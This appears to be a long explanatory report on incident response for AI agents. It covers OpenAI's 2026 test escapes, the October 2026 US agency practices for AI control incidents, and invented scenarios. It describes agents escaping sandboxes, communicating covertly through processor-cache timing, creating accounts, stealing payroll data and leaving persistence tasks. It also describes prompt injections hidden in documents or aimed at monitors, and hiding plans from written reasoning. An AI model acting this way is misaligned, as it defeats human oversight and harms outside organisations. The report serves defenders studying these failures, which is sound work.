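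The companies' actions do not show whether they consulted any of the published guides, because ordinary procedures also all include preserving files, revoking credentials and rebuilding servers. The guides therefore should not be blamed for OpenAI's delays or credited with Hugging Face's speed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the security advisory firm's experts thought OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. Without an agreed standard, outsiders can say that a response was slow but have difficulty saying what the company should have done and by when.

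A single incident can show that a particular step may fail, as the repair of 5 July did, but not how often that step fails elsewhere. The public also hears mostly about incidents that a developer noticed and chose to disclose, so tests that somebody stopped within minutes are probably underrepresented.

Outside investigations could make the record more reliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, and whether agents deceived people or worked together. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. CoSAI's five questions for investigators don't cover how a model was trained, which is reasonable for a company that rents one. METR accepts that a full investigation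 could take weeks or months and suggests shorter ones first, to give the public and affected parties the basic facts. OpenAI published its own technical report 36 days after admitting its involvement.

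## The US practices of October 2026 for AI agents that act outside their task

When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, the published guides had no sample playbook for an agent that misbehaves without an attacker, and no procedure for warning an outside organisation whose systems the agent had entered. On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices that cover both problems. NSA gathers signals intelligence and advises on protecting sensitive government systems. Its Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) wrote the practices with CISA and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced AI models.

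### Which organisations the agencies have in mind

"Super intelligence" (SI) in the agencies' title means artificial intelligence of any ability. According to ExecutiveGov, the executive order behind the term applies to official communications and non-statutory documents, so the same systems are still called "artificial intelligence" in Acts of Congress.

The agencies also define an SI agent broadly, as any AI system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act by itself towards a goal. An assistant that books meeting rooms would qualify. However, the practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long-horizon (many-step) tasks under limited human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

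CISA has described the audience more narrowly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes it as singling out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Developers reduce safeguards in some tests so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models that entered Hugging Face were running without their usual guardrails.

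By contrast, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use SI to adopt the practices, in a press release of 20 October. That would include a dentist with a booking chatbot, who has no training run to pause or model to preserve. The dentist could still use the advice on limiting an agent's access, but would have to pick it out from steps meant for laboratories.

### Actions that nobody instructed

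In an SI control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. The limits may define the task or protect human oversight. They may also be implicit, so an agent that writes to the police can cause a control incident even if the operator never thought to forbid it.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection. In the case of the leaking assistant, the contractor who hid the sentence is an adversarial source, so the email counts as instructed even though the agency never wanted it. An action also counts as instructed if the model is acting on a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into it. The agencies do not treat prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as "the primary cause" of a control incident.

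The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers on its own initiative. But some of the agencies' examples of control incidents have nothing to do with computer security, such as an agent that moves machinery, contacts outside people or makes payments without authorisation. CISA's January 2025 definition would not cover most of these.

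The distinction helps an investigator decide where to look. They should ask about the text and its writer after a prompt injection, but if the action was uninstructed, they should ask about the model's training, the wording of its task and whether similar models would do the same.

Some cases are hard to classify even with all the facts. In June and July, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a shared server. An agent that broke a rule because of another agent's note had a kind of instruction, but it came from neither the operator nor an adversary in the ordinary sense. It seems best to treat the agents as a group, since the definition refers to "one or more" of them and nobody outside the group had instructed them.

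Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions describe every target as simulated is arguably doing what its operator asked. But the agencies include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error among their examples. The classification may depend largely on whether the model had signs that the target was real and carried on anyway.

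NSA's press release describes control incidents less precisely, as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". The leaking assistant's email would count under that wording, because no user intended it. An escape that reached only the developer's own network might not count, although the joint definition includes incidents that affect no outside party. An organisation that copies a definition into its own plan should use the joint one.

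The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might discover that a connection meant for sending logs also reaches the internet, and the operator might close it before the agent uses it.

The definition leaves open how serious an action must be to count as "significant". The agencies say severity may affect which practices apply, but list severity scores among the areas for future work. For now, each organisation has to write its own scale. One laboratory could therefore record an escape as a major incident while another would record it as a near-miss, which would make their reports hard to compare.

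### Ten practices and the controls they extend

The agencies build on Revision 3 of SP 800-61, by Nelson and colleagues, and on the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, whose codes they attach to individual steps. For example, they label the step of limiting an agent's access PR.AA-05, which covers access permissions and least privilege (giving an account only the access it needs). A security team that already reports against the framework can assign each new step to whoever handles the matching control.

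| Stage | Practice | Conventional control it extends | What it adds for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Least privilege, restricted networks, secure development | Limits on messages between agents and on copying models |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Drills, severity ratings, risk approval | Risk assessment before training runs and evaluations |
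| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Alerts from machines and networks | Records of the model's reasoning and tool use |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing monitors | Protection of logs | Treating a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Copies of disks, memory and logs | Copies of the model and records of blocked actions |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Containment and eradication | Automatic shutdown, and a pause for similar agents |
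| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Clean rebuilds and testing | Replaying the incident, and avoiding harmful lessons in training |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notices to customers and partners | Warnings to outsiders whose systems the agent entered |
| Report | 9. Government | Reports to CISA and law enforcement | A voluntary account of the agent's behaviour for CAISSI and SISC |
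| Report | 10. The public | Public disclosure | Details of control incidents, where appropriate |

The practices make reporting a separate stage, whereas Cichonski and colleagues covered notifying others under analysis and containment. Reporting comes last in the table, but the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* stresses that it runs through the whole lifecycle. A laboratory that waited until after recovery to report would repeat one of the summer's delays.

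### Preparing for an agent that looks for weaknesses

Practice 1 starts from ordinary least privilege and adds controls for systems that act by themselves. Operators should tell each agent the scope and limits of its task. Where possible, they should run it on single-use machines, so that anything it leaves behind is discarded with the machine after the task. They should restrict network access, ideally to an allowlist of permitted destinations, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.

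The agencies focus particularly on ways an agent could copy a model's weights (its parameters) or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. A copy running elsewhere would survive a shutdown. The agencies also want a written control policy that specifies how to respond to defined scenarios, and software to enforce it. Such a policy would have helped OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, who had to decide for themselves whether to let the test continue.

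The most important change is that the agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Conventionally, a security team can reasonably postpone fixing a flaw on an internal server that no outsider can reach, but the flaw becomes urgent if a capable agent is already working inside the network.

OpenAI's tests support this assumption. After the Hugging Face incident, it reduced its training systems' connections to the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard, the agents it then used to search for weaknesses found flaws in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited forms of internet access. An allowlist of necessary services would probably have permitted those connections. Allowlists are still useful because they leave fewer services to defend, but each service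 on the list needs testing as a possible way out.

Controlling messages between agents can be just as hard. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. A list of approved message channels would not include this method, and a network monitor would detect no traffic. Running agents on separate physical machines would remove the shared cache but cost more.

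The agencies recommend red-teaming the controls, with people and AI systems trying to defeat them before an attacker or an agent does. They say AI systems should do this only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet. This tests the controls against the capabilities they must withstand, but if a model succeeds, it has reached the internet. A safer arrangement would put the test network inside a second closed network, so that a model that escaped the first would still not reach the internet. The agencies list red-teaming for critical systems as another area for future work.

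Under Practice 2, which is about people, organisations should set criteria for recognising and scoring incidents, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has reached them. They should assess risk before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment, and begin or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied. One assessment may cover several runs, which saves work, but a general approval for "cybersecurity tests" could still be in force after a much stronger model has replaced the one leaders had in mind. Repeating the assessment whenever the model or its access changes would prevent this.

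The agencies also recommend independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established incident response firms. Response firms know how to trace an intruder through a network, whereas METR studies how models behave. OpenAI used both kinds of organisation after the Hugging Face incident, but it limited the outside researchers' time and scope, which was a more serious weakness than their lack of a security firm's experience.

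### Watching the agent and protecting the monitor

Under practice 3, the operator defines each agent's boundary and permitted actions, then monitors four layers: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. The model layer includes the agent's written reasoning and outputs. The harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to tools.

Suppose an agent assigned to repair a program starts scanning for other computers. Its reasoning may mention the plan, the harness records the command, the host records the program that starts, and the network records the connections. If the agent leaves the plan out of its reasoning, the other three records remain. CoSAI's telemetry list includes much less about the host.

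The agencies also suggest canaries, such as a login key that no legitimate task requires. If somebody uses the key, an agent has probably gone beyond its limits. A canary can reveal an escape that the operator did not foresee, because it doesn't depend on how the agent got out. These canaries are unrelated to OWASP's canary inputs.

Practice 4 covers the security of the monitors. Agents should have no access to the monitoring processes or logs, and operators should red-team the monitors as well as the controls. Operators should also assume that a model's output may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor. For example, if the monitor is a language model, the agent's output could include a prompt injection that tells the monitor to report nothing unusual.

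Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because people cannot read all the data. Johnson interprets the agencies as warning against relying only on AI for this. The sentence he quotes is about red-teaming, not monitoring, but his interpretation fits practice 5, which calls for people to verify the key facts of an incident. A laboratory could follow the advice by having people check a sample of the records that the monitor marked as harmless.

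### Preserving the model as evidence

Practice 5 extends the usual copying of disks and memory to the model's weights, its intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the environment it was running in, as far as the investigation requires. CoSAI's forensic copies already included weights, so the main additions are the checkpoints and the records of actions that the controls rejected.

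A model's weights change with each update during training, so the version that escaped may no longer exist within days. If the laboratory has saved checkpoints, investigators can give earlier versions the same task many times and look for the point at which the behaviour appears. If it first appears after a particular stage of training, they can look for its cause there.

Storage should not be a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would fill 200 terabytes, which costs little compared with training. Security is the greater problem, because a preserved copy of a model that has already escaped once needs the same protection as a model in use.

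Blocked actions are worth logging because they may show that an agent is persisting before it succeeds. The three attempts that OpenAI's rebuilt server blocked on 6 July gave such a warning, and a log of only successful actions would have omitted them.

Laboratories should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that allow investigators to reconstruct each agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it took in one attempt at a task. The agencies recommend analysing the logs with help from a model outside the family of the one under investigation, because related models may overlook the same kinds of behaviour. Investigators should also look for similar agents that took part in the incident or got past the same controls.

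The National Law Review recommends that companies reconcile this advice with their data deletion rules before an incident occurs. A transcript of a break-in may contain the victim's passwords and its customers' records, so a laboratory that preserves everything may also be holding stolen information. The laboratory can restrict access to the original and remove that information from copies meant for wider use.

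### Shutting down before the cause is known

Practice 6 calls for automatic shutdown of the affected trajectories and a pause for similar agents. The laboratory then revokes the credentials the agents accessed, rebuilds compromised environments and removes anything that would let an agent return, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden communication channel.

The Vanguard USA lists the events for which the agencies want a shutdown policy: unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering. A monitor outage may have an innocent cause, such as a full disk, but the agencies still want a policy for it because without monitoring, an operator cannot know whether an agent is within its limits. A laboratory can usually stop a test and repeat it later, but most businesses would not stop taking payments because a log server had failed.

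Pausing similar agents goes further than containment in the earlier guides, which dealt mostly with the system that had visibly failed. If several copies of a model are running, a weakness in one is likely to exist in the others. A laboratory has to know where the copies are to pause them all, and OpenAI did not know this in July.

A deployer that uses the practices could add automatic shutdown to the decision trees that Saul recommended, and decide in advance which tasks software may stop automatically and who takes over those tasks.

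### Conditions for restarting an agent

Practice 7 sets several conditions for resuming agent activity. The National Law Review gives the fullest account of them:

1. The laboratory rebuilds from verified copies of the weights, harness code, container images and tool settings.
2. It patches the vulnerabilities that the agent exploited, or reports them to someone who can.
3. It confirms that monitors, logs, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.
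4. It checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded steps.
5. It documents the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and prepares an after-action report.

Under Practice 2, senior leaders must also be satisfied with the risk before activity resumes, so engineers who want to restart work cannot decide this alone.

The first condition gives less assurance for a model than for a server. A server image made before an intrusion is clean because the intruder had not yet arrived. A verified copy of a model's weights has not been altered, but the model may have the same tendency to look for a way out, so the laboratory still has to test how it behaves.

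The fourth condition is also limited because a replay tests only the route that the agent took. It would not have revealed the second flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 8 July. A replay is more useful for testing a monitor that recognises attempts to leave the test environment by any route. Laboratories should do fresh red-teaming as well as the replay.

The agencies give separate advice, called "training-safe recovery", for incidents during training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent breaks into a server to find the answers and gets a high score, training on that attempt would teach the model to break into servers.

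Penalizing every attempt that the monitor catches is risky because the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour, for instance by leaving its plan out of its written reasoning. The agencies ask for a recovery that neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes later misconduct harder to detect. One approach is to remove the attempt from the training data and return to a checkpoint from before the model learned from it. This loses some training progress and is possible only if the laboratory saved that checkpoint.

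### Reporting to victims, government and the public

The last three practices separate the people who need a warning from those who want to learn from the case.

| Recipient | What the laboratory sends | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Notice, timelines and transcripts | Voluntary, unless law or contract requires it |
| CISA and law enforcement | Reports of cybersecurity incidents | Applicable legal requirements |
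| CAISSI and SISC | Control incidents and near-misses, with an explanation of the agent's unsanctioned actions | Voluntary, after any mandatory reports |
| The public | Details of the incident, where appropriate | Voluntary, unless law requires disclosure |

Affected parties include organisations whose systems the agent used to reach another organisation's. Notifying them as well as the final target is an improvement, because they have also lost control of their systems, which may still contain the agent's tools or accounts. Sharing transcripts is especially helpful because the victim's own logs might show that a file left its server, while the transcript shows how the agent found the file and what it tried next.

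CISA receives reports because existing law covers intrusions, whoever or whatever carries them out. Reports to CAISSI and SISC have a different purpose, so the agencies ask laboratories to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only list the systems it compromised. CAISSI could then compare cases from several laboratories and look for behaviour that different models share. Near-misses would give it many more cases.

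A company may hesitate to send such a report for fear of liability. The liability protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may not cover a report sent directly to NIST or NSA instead of through the Department of Homeland Security, and an explanation of why a model made an unauthorised payment may not count as a threat indicator. The agencies could encourage reports by stating what protection applies.

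The National Law Review also notes that the agencies do not mention legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential. It suggests that companies, where appropriate, conduct investigations and write after-action reports under a lawyer's direction. This may protect a company in court, but it could also delay giving a victim the timeline it needs to begin its own search. A laboratory can reduce this conflict by sending victims the facts immediately and keeping its legal analysis separate.

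The agencies ask laboratories to disclose details publicly as early as feasible, which leaves the timing to the laboratories. Congress may add firmer duties for some companies. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### The complaint that victims come last

The sharpest criticism comes from the TechRadar article cited earlier for its count of incidents. Its author's company, Mitiga, stands to gain if possible victims spend more on detecting agents. The article praises the practices as the first joint government attempt to apply incident response to this kind of failure, but argues that they serve a handful of laboratories and neglect the tens of thousands of organisations that use the laboratories' products. None of the victims the article lists was training or evaluating an agent when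 an agent reached it.

He also objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection, which a company using an agent has to worry about. He notes that the four monitoring layers omit identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions a deployed agent uses. The agencies tell a laboratory to revoke the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and revoke the rest.

His alternative is a parallel list for organisations on the receiving end:

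| Stage | Laboratory, under the practices | Possible victim, in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitors the model, harness, host and network | Learns what each agent account normally does in its own systems, and sets alerts for changes |
| Respond | Revokes credentials under its control | Revokes its own tokens and looks for new apps, altered code and notes left for other agents |
| Recover | Replays the incident against its monitors | Replays the incident against its own alerts before readmitting the agent |
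| Report | Notifies victims, CISA, CAISSI and SISC | Reports the intrusion to CISA, law enforcement and the platforms the agent abused |

The agencies answer much of the complaint by stating that they wrote for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The author overstates his case when he calls these the only audience the document names, since he quotes its sentence about deployers. Victims can already use SP 800-61, and ordinary procedures worked reasonably well for Hugging Face. Victims also benefit from what the practices require of others, particularly the notices, the transcripts and the channel for reporting an agent to its developer. OWASP's and CoSAI's guides include procedures for prompt injection.

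NSA's press release weakens this defence. If all organisations that use SI should adopt the practices, they can fairly ask why the steps fit them so badly.

The point about identity applies even to laboratories. Records of logins and new accounts are an obvious place to look for the administrator account that OpenAI's agents created on 19 July. The agencies include credential management in preparation, and ExecutiveGov says they cite a joint CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. But a laboratory that monitored only the four named layers could miss an agent using a valid account in another service. Adding identity as a fifth layer would be a small change.

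Customers of a hosted agent need that layer more, because the supplier usually has the model, harness and host, and they may have little besides their own record of what the agent's account did. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop asked for stronger control of the service accounts, credentials and permissions agents use. NIST's planned update of SP 800-61 would be a good place to cover that layer.

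SANS raises a similar concern in a readiness questionnaire, which asks whether an organisation's plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. SANS sells security training, but an organisation can answer the question without buying any. An organisation without an answer could start by listing its AI suppliers' security contacts.

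### Reception, and what laboratories have done

Johnson called the practices the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the closed environments in which companies test AI models. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care. It predicts that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and the exchange of documents before trials. Lawyers wrote the article, and their clients would need advice on all of these. Still, courts sometimes consider voluntary standards when deciding what care a company should have taken, so a laboratory has a reason to follow the practices even though no agency will enforce them.

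By early December 2026, no laboratory appeared to have publicly adopted the practices. A company might follow them without saying so, because a future claimant could cite a public announcement as a promise. Members of NIST's Task Group 8 commented on the practices, but this did not commit them to comply.

OpenAI has taken several similar steps. It paused training of its most advanced models after an agent reached the internet on 20 September. Engadget reports that it restarted on 1 October, 15 days before the agencies published the practices. On 23 October, it announced that it would train these models in an "offline world" of stored web pages, without live internet access. It also patched the flaws that its red-teaming agents had found, and it reported those flaws to suppliers.

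OpenAI's policy of 18 November goes further in some respects. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release to customers. It monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions. These measures closely match the agencies' advice on monitoring, risk assessment and senior approval. The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than the practices, prompted at least the earlier changes.

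OpenAI's restart also shows how much discretion the practices leave companies. OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it has not said which improvements would be enough. Under practice 7 it would document the remaining risk when it changed this policy, though outsiders would learn the reasons only if it published them.

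Because the practices are voluntary, they cannot spread the burden of isolation evenly among companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them, and questioned whether the safety benefit would justify that burden for a company acting alone. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change, so at least two competitors were already bearing part of the burden when the practices appeared.

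## Three incidents handled under each playbook

Four documents deal with AI incidents at length: CISA's playbook of January 2025, OWASP's guide, CoSAI's framework, and the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 (the October practices). The easiest way to see how they differ is to apply all four to the same invented incidents. For each one, a responder needs to know whether it counts as an AI incident, what to do first, what evidence to keep, whom to tell and when the response is over.

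### Phases on a common scale

The four documents divide a response differently, but they can be compared using the functions in Revision 3 of SP 800-61. CoSAI has matched these functions to the SANS steps, with Govern, Identify and Protect as preparation and Respond as containment and eradication. The table matches all four documents to the functions in the same way.

| Function in Revision 3 | CISA playbook | OWASP guide | CoSAI framework | October practices |
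|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | None | Preparation: roles, risk register, severity scores | Preparation: authority to deploy models, supplier contracts | Prepare: risk assessment, approval by senior leaders |
| Identify | None | Preparation: inventory, model cards | Preparation: inventory, threat modelling | Prepare: map of the ways an agent could persist |
| Protect | None | Preparation: review of existing controls, staff training | Preparation: guardrails, encryption, tested backups | Prepare: single-use machines, network allowlist |
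| Detect | Sharing: warnings about malicious activity | Detection and analysis | Detection and analysis | Detect: monitoring, security of the monitors |
| Respond | Sharing: report to CISA, enhanced coordination | Containment and eradication; notification | Containment and eradication; notices to users and regulators | Respond: evidence, shutdown. Report: victims, government, public |
| Recover | None | Recovery | Recovery | Recover: verified containment before restart |
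| Identify (Improvement) | Sharing: causes and lessons | Post-incident activity | Post-incident activity | Recover: after-action report |

CISA's column is mostly empty because its playbook covers only the exchange of information. The October practices treat reporting as a separate stage, but Revision 3 has no separate function for it. A team that tracks its work by function would therefore record most of those reports under Respond.

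The playbooks also put analysis in different phases. Suppose a team declares an incident at nine in the morning, finds the cause at three in the afternoon and disconnects the system ten minutes later. In Revision 3, investigating a declared incident is part of Respond, so the response begins at nine. Under the OWASP and CoSAI phases, the team is still in detection and analysis until three. Companies comparing response times need to check that they measured from the same point.

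### A repair estimate with a hidden sentence

Suppose a home insurance company has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions using claim files and the repair estimates that customers upload. Someone uploads an estimate containing a sentence in white type that instructs any AI system reading it to add the names and telephone numbers of five recent claimants to every answer about storm damage. That person then asks about storm damage and collects the details. Over nine days, 40 other customers ask similar questions and also receive claimants' details, until one of them complains.

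This is an incident under CISA's definition because the man was allowed to upload an estimate and ask a question but had no authority to see other people's records. OWASP counts it because the assistant exposed sensitive data, whether or not anyone intended it. In CoSAI's framework it is an indirect prompt injection, and CoSAI gives an almost identical example of that type, in which somebody plants content where an AI system will use it and the system discloses restricted information.

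The October practices exclude the leak because the man with the estimate is an adversarial source who directed the assistant. The company could use the agencies' advice on keeping evidence, but it would have to treat the leak as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

Under CISA's playbook, the company would first decide who may see its report and then send it, which would not stop the leak. Under the OWASP guide, leaked customer records would probably make the incident critical, so the team would have 15 minutes to begin containment and would have to send hourly updates to the people who need to know. The team can meet that deadline by restricting access to the model, which in practice means taking the assistant off the website.

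CoSAI's containment step for a RAG system is narrower. The team quarantines the data source, in this case the folder of customer uploads, while the assistant keeps answering questions about insurance cover. This is less disruptive, but it works only if the team already knows that an upload caused the leak. When the complaint arrives, the team has only one customer's account of a strange answer, so it should take the assistant offline first, then find the estimate in the retrieval records and bring the assistant back without the uploads.

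**Evidence.** The team needs the estimate, the record of who uploaded it, its entry in the search index and all 41 customers' conversations. CoSAI lists most of this, including the state of the vector store, but its sample playbook for prompt injection could destroy some of it. When the malicious text is in a retrieved document, the workflow filters or removes the content, alerts the security team and then logs the incident, with no step for copying the document first.

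CISA's checklist includes the adversarial prompt and the model's response. A hurried responder could easily enter the customers' harmless questions about storm damage instead of the attacker's prompt, which is the white sentence in the estimate. A report without that sentence would be almost useless to another company. The responses also need editing before they leave the company, because they contain claimants' names and numbers, and CoSAI tells organisations to remove personal information from incident reports.

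**Notices.** The claimants have lost their privacy, so the company has to work out which breach laws apply. CoSAI points to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, US health privacy rules and the separate notification laws of all 50 US states, and advises organisations to consult a lawyer. It also recommends telling the AI provider about vulnerabilities. OWASP adds that organisations should record when each notice went out and to whom. The company should also ask the 40 customers to delete the records they received, which CoSAI's sample workflow does not include.

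CISA's playbook sets no condition for ending a response, since a partner can keep sharing information for as long as it has any. OWASP and CoSAI both recommend that the team repeat the attack before the system returns to normal use. CoSAI also recommends a gradual return, with leaders' approval at important points, and a review within one to two weeks.

Once the team has deleted the estimate, asking about storm damage again will produce a clean answer, but this shows only that this estimate is gone. The team should also upload a new estimate, with a different hidden sentence, to a test copy of the system. If the assistant follows that sentence, the weakness remains. The company should then keep customers' uploads out of the general document store, or prevent the assistant from retrieving one customer's file while answering another customer.

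### A refund rule that does not exist

Suppose an online shop accepts returns of unopened mattresses within 30 days. Its chatbot tells some customers they can sleep on a mattress for 100 nights and then return it for a full refund. After two months, a customer who was denied a refund publishes a screenshot of the chat. The shop searches its logs and finds the false rule in 60 of 3,000 conversations about returns.

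To decide which playbook applies, the team first has to find out where the rule came from. The quickest way is to look at what the chatbot retrieved for those 60 answers. If it retrieved an old page about a 100-night offer, the chatbot repeated what the page said and the shop should delete the page. If somebody recently edited the returns page without permission, the shop has a security incident and CISA's playbook applies. In this example, none of the retrieved documents mentions 100 nights, so the model made up the rule.

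The false rule falls outside CISA's definition because there was no attacker or tampering, but it counts under OWASP's broader definition. The OWASP guide suggests that organisations ask how to contain an incident in which an AI system is the source of false or harmful actions. It says later sections will help answer this, but its event-specific procedures all deal with attacks.

In its advice on applying SP 800-61, CoSAI tells organisations to include hallucinations in their incident policies and to write a playbook for the "hallucination of critical data". However, CoSAI excludes hallucinations from its own work, so it does not provide such a playbook for the shop to use.

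The October practices would apply only if the chatbot did more than make statements. Their definition covers significant actions that breach limits on an agent's task or on human oversight, and a false statement about mattresses is hard to describe that way. Suppose the shop had connected the chatbot to its payment system and told it to leave refunds to staff, but it had started issuing them. The National Law Review lists unauthorised financial transactions among the agencies' examples of control incidents. The honest customers who asked for the refunds would be neither the operator nor an adversarial source, so the payments would arguably be uninstructed.

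The most useful first step is in CoSAI's executive summary, which suggests disabling tools, restricting high-risk features or putting a person in the loop during containment. The shop can send all refund questions to its staff and let the chatbot keep answering questions about sizes and delivery. This takes minutes and works even if nobody knows why the model invented the rule. The shop can also appoint what OWASP calls a prompt injection and abuse analyst, whose work includes confirming harm linked to hallucinations.

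The shop must keep the raw answers because it may not be able to reproduce them. How long it must keep them depends on the false promise. A customer who bought a mattress on the day of the wrong answer might ask for a refund 100 nights later, when a log kept for only 90 days would be gone. The shop should copy the 60 conversations to a separate file as soon as it finds them.

The 60 customers need to hear from the shop more than anyone else, but neither OWASP nor CoSAI has a procedure for correcting a false answer. OWASP's crisis communication advice covers spokespersons and approval of public statements, which would help the shop respond to the screenshot. The case would not be useful to CISA.

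None of the documents gives a condition for closing the incident, so the shop has to set its own. Before the chatbot handles returns again, the shop could require it to give at least 150 correct answers in a row, on questions as varied as those customers ask. The chatbot gave the false rule in 2 per cent of conversations, so without a repair it would pass this test only about 5 per cent of the time. Closing the incident also requires the shop to write to all 60 customers and decide what to do for those who relied on the rule, because some of the harm would remain after the tests.

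### An agent in a payroll company's server

Suppose a laboratory is testing an AI agent's ability to repair software and tells it to use only the machines in the test network. The agent exploits a flaw in the gateway that supplies software packages and uses it to reach the internet. There it finds a published login key for a design agency's web server. On that server it finds a second key, for a payroll company whose website the agency maintains. It copies a file with the pay of 2,000 people and leaves a scheduled task that would let it return. Nobody instructed it to do any of this, either directly or through something it read.

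#### The laboratory's response

The laboratory has a control incident under the October practices because the agent took significant, uninstructed actions that broke an explicit limit. The event also meets OWASP's definition, since the AI's behaviour had harmful and unintended results, and it fits CoSAI's entry for rogue agents.

CISA's definition fits less well because the payroll server is not an AI system, and no AI system created it or enables it to work. The laboratory's own systems may qualify because the agent broke through the gateway, but the definition would then cover only the lesser part of the harm. The checklist is still usable because it has a place for external systems that a model could reach, and CISA accepts information that does not meet the definition.

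Under the October practices, the laboratory should automatically shut down the agent's run and pause similar agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, the agencies also recommend using single-use machines as part of preparation and preserving the agent's environment after an incident. If the system discards each machine when a run ends, an automatic shutdown could delete evidence that investigators need. The shutdown should therefore stop the agent, disconnect the machine and suspend its disposal.

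CoSAI would have the laboratory disable the agent's tools and tighten its permissions, which would also stop this run but leave the scheduled task on the payroll server. The agencies ask laboratories to remove an agent's ways of getting back in, but this laboratory has no right to log in to the payroll company's server and delete the task. Doing so would be a second break-in and might destroy the victim's evidence. Only the payroll company can finish the containment, so the laboratory needs to contact it within minutes, without waiting for the reporting stage.

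Its first message can give just the name of the server, the times, the key the agent used and a description of the scheduled task. The full transcript can follow. The design agency needs a similar message, because its server holds the published key's account and perhaps other clients' keys. According to the National Law Review, the agencies also suggest sharing lessons with model developers and providers of evaluations and infrastructure, so the maker of the package gateway should hear about the flaw. The laboratory sends CISA and law enforcement any reports the law requires, and may also report to CAISSI and SISC.

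Besides the environment, the laboratory keeps the model's weights, checkpoints and logs. The response ends when it has met the agencies' conditions for restarting.

None of those conditions depends on the victim, according to the National Law Review's summary. The laboratory could meet them all and resume its tests while the payroll company was still looking for altered files. A laboratory could easily add its own condition that each affected party has confirmed receipt of the notice and has the information it asked for.

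#### The payroll company's response

At first, the payroll company sees only that somebody used the design agency's key at two in the morning, from the agency's own address. Nothing in this suggests AI. OWASP lists unauthorised use of a login key as a sign of an ordinary compromise. Its definition would make this an AI incident because an AI system caused it, but the company cannot know that until the laboratory calls.

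Conventional procedures work well for the company at this stage. After telephoning the design agency to rule out an innocent explanation, it can follow the steps of the stolen-password example. Investigators can answer the standard questions about how the intruder got in, moved and kept access, and should find the scheduled task when they answer the last one. The 2,000 people have lost their privacy even though no human intended the theft, so the company must also find out which laws require it to notify them and the clients that employ them.

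The response changes when the laboratory calls. The four documents contain no procedure for a victim in this position, but the SANS readiness questionnaire is a fair outline. The payroll company should request the transcript, a list of every file the agent opened or copied, any accounts or keys it used, and confirmation of who can now see the stolen file. Asking the laboratory to delete the file at once could destroy the best evidence of what the agent took, so it would be better for the laboratory to lock the file away until both investigations are over.

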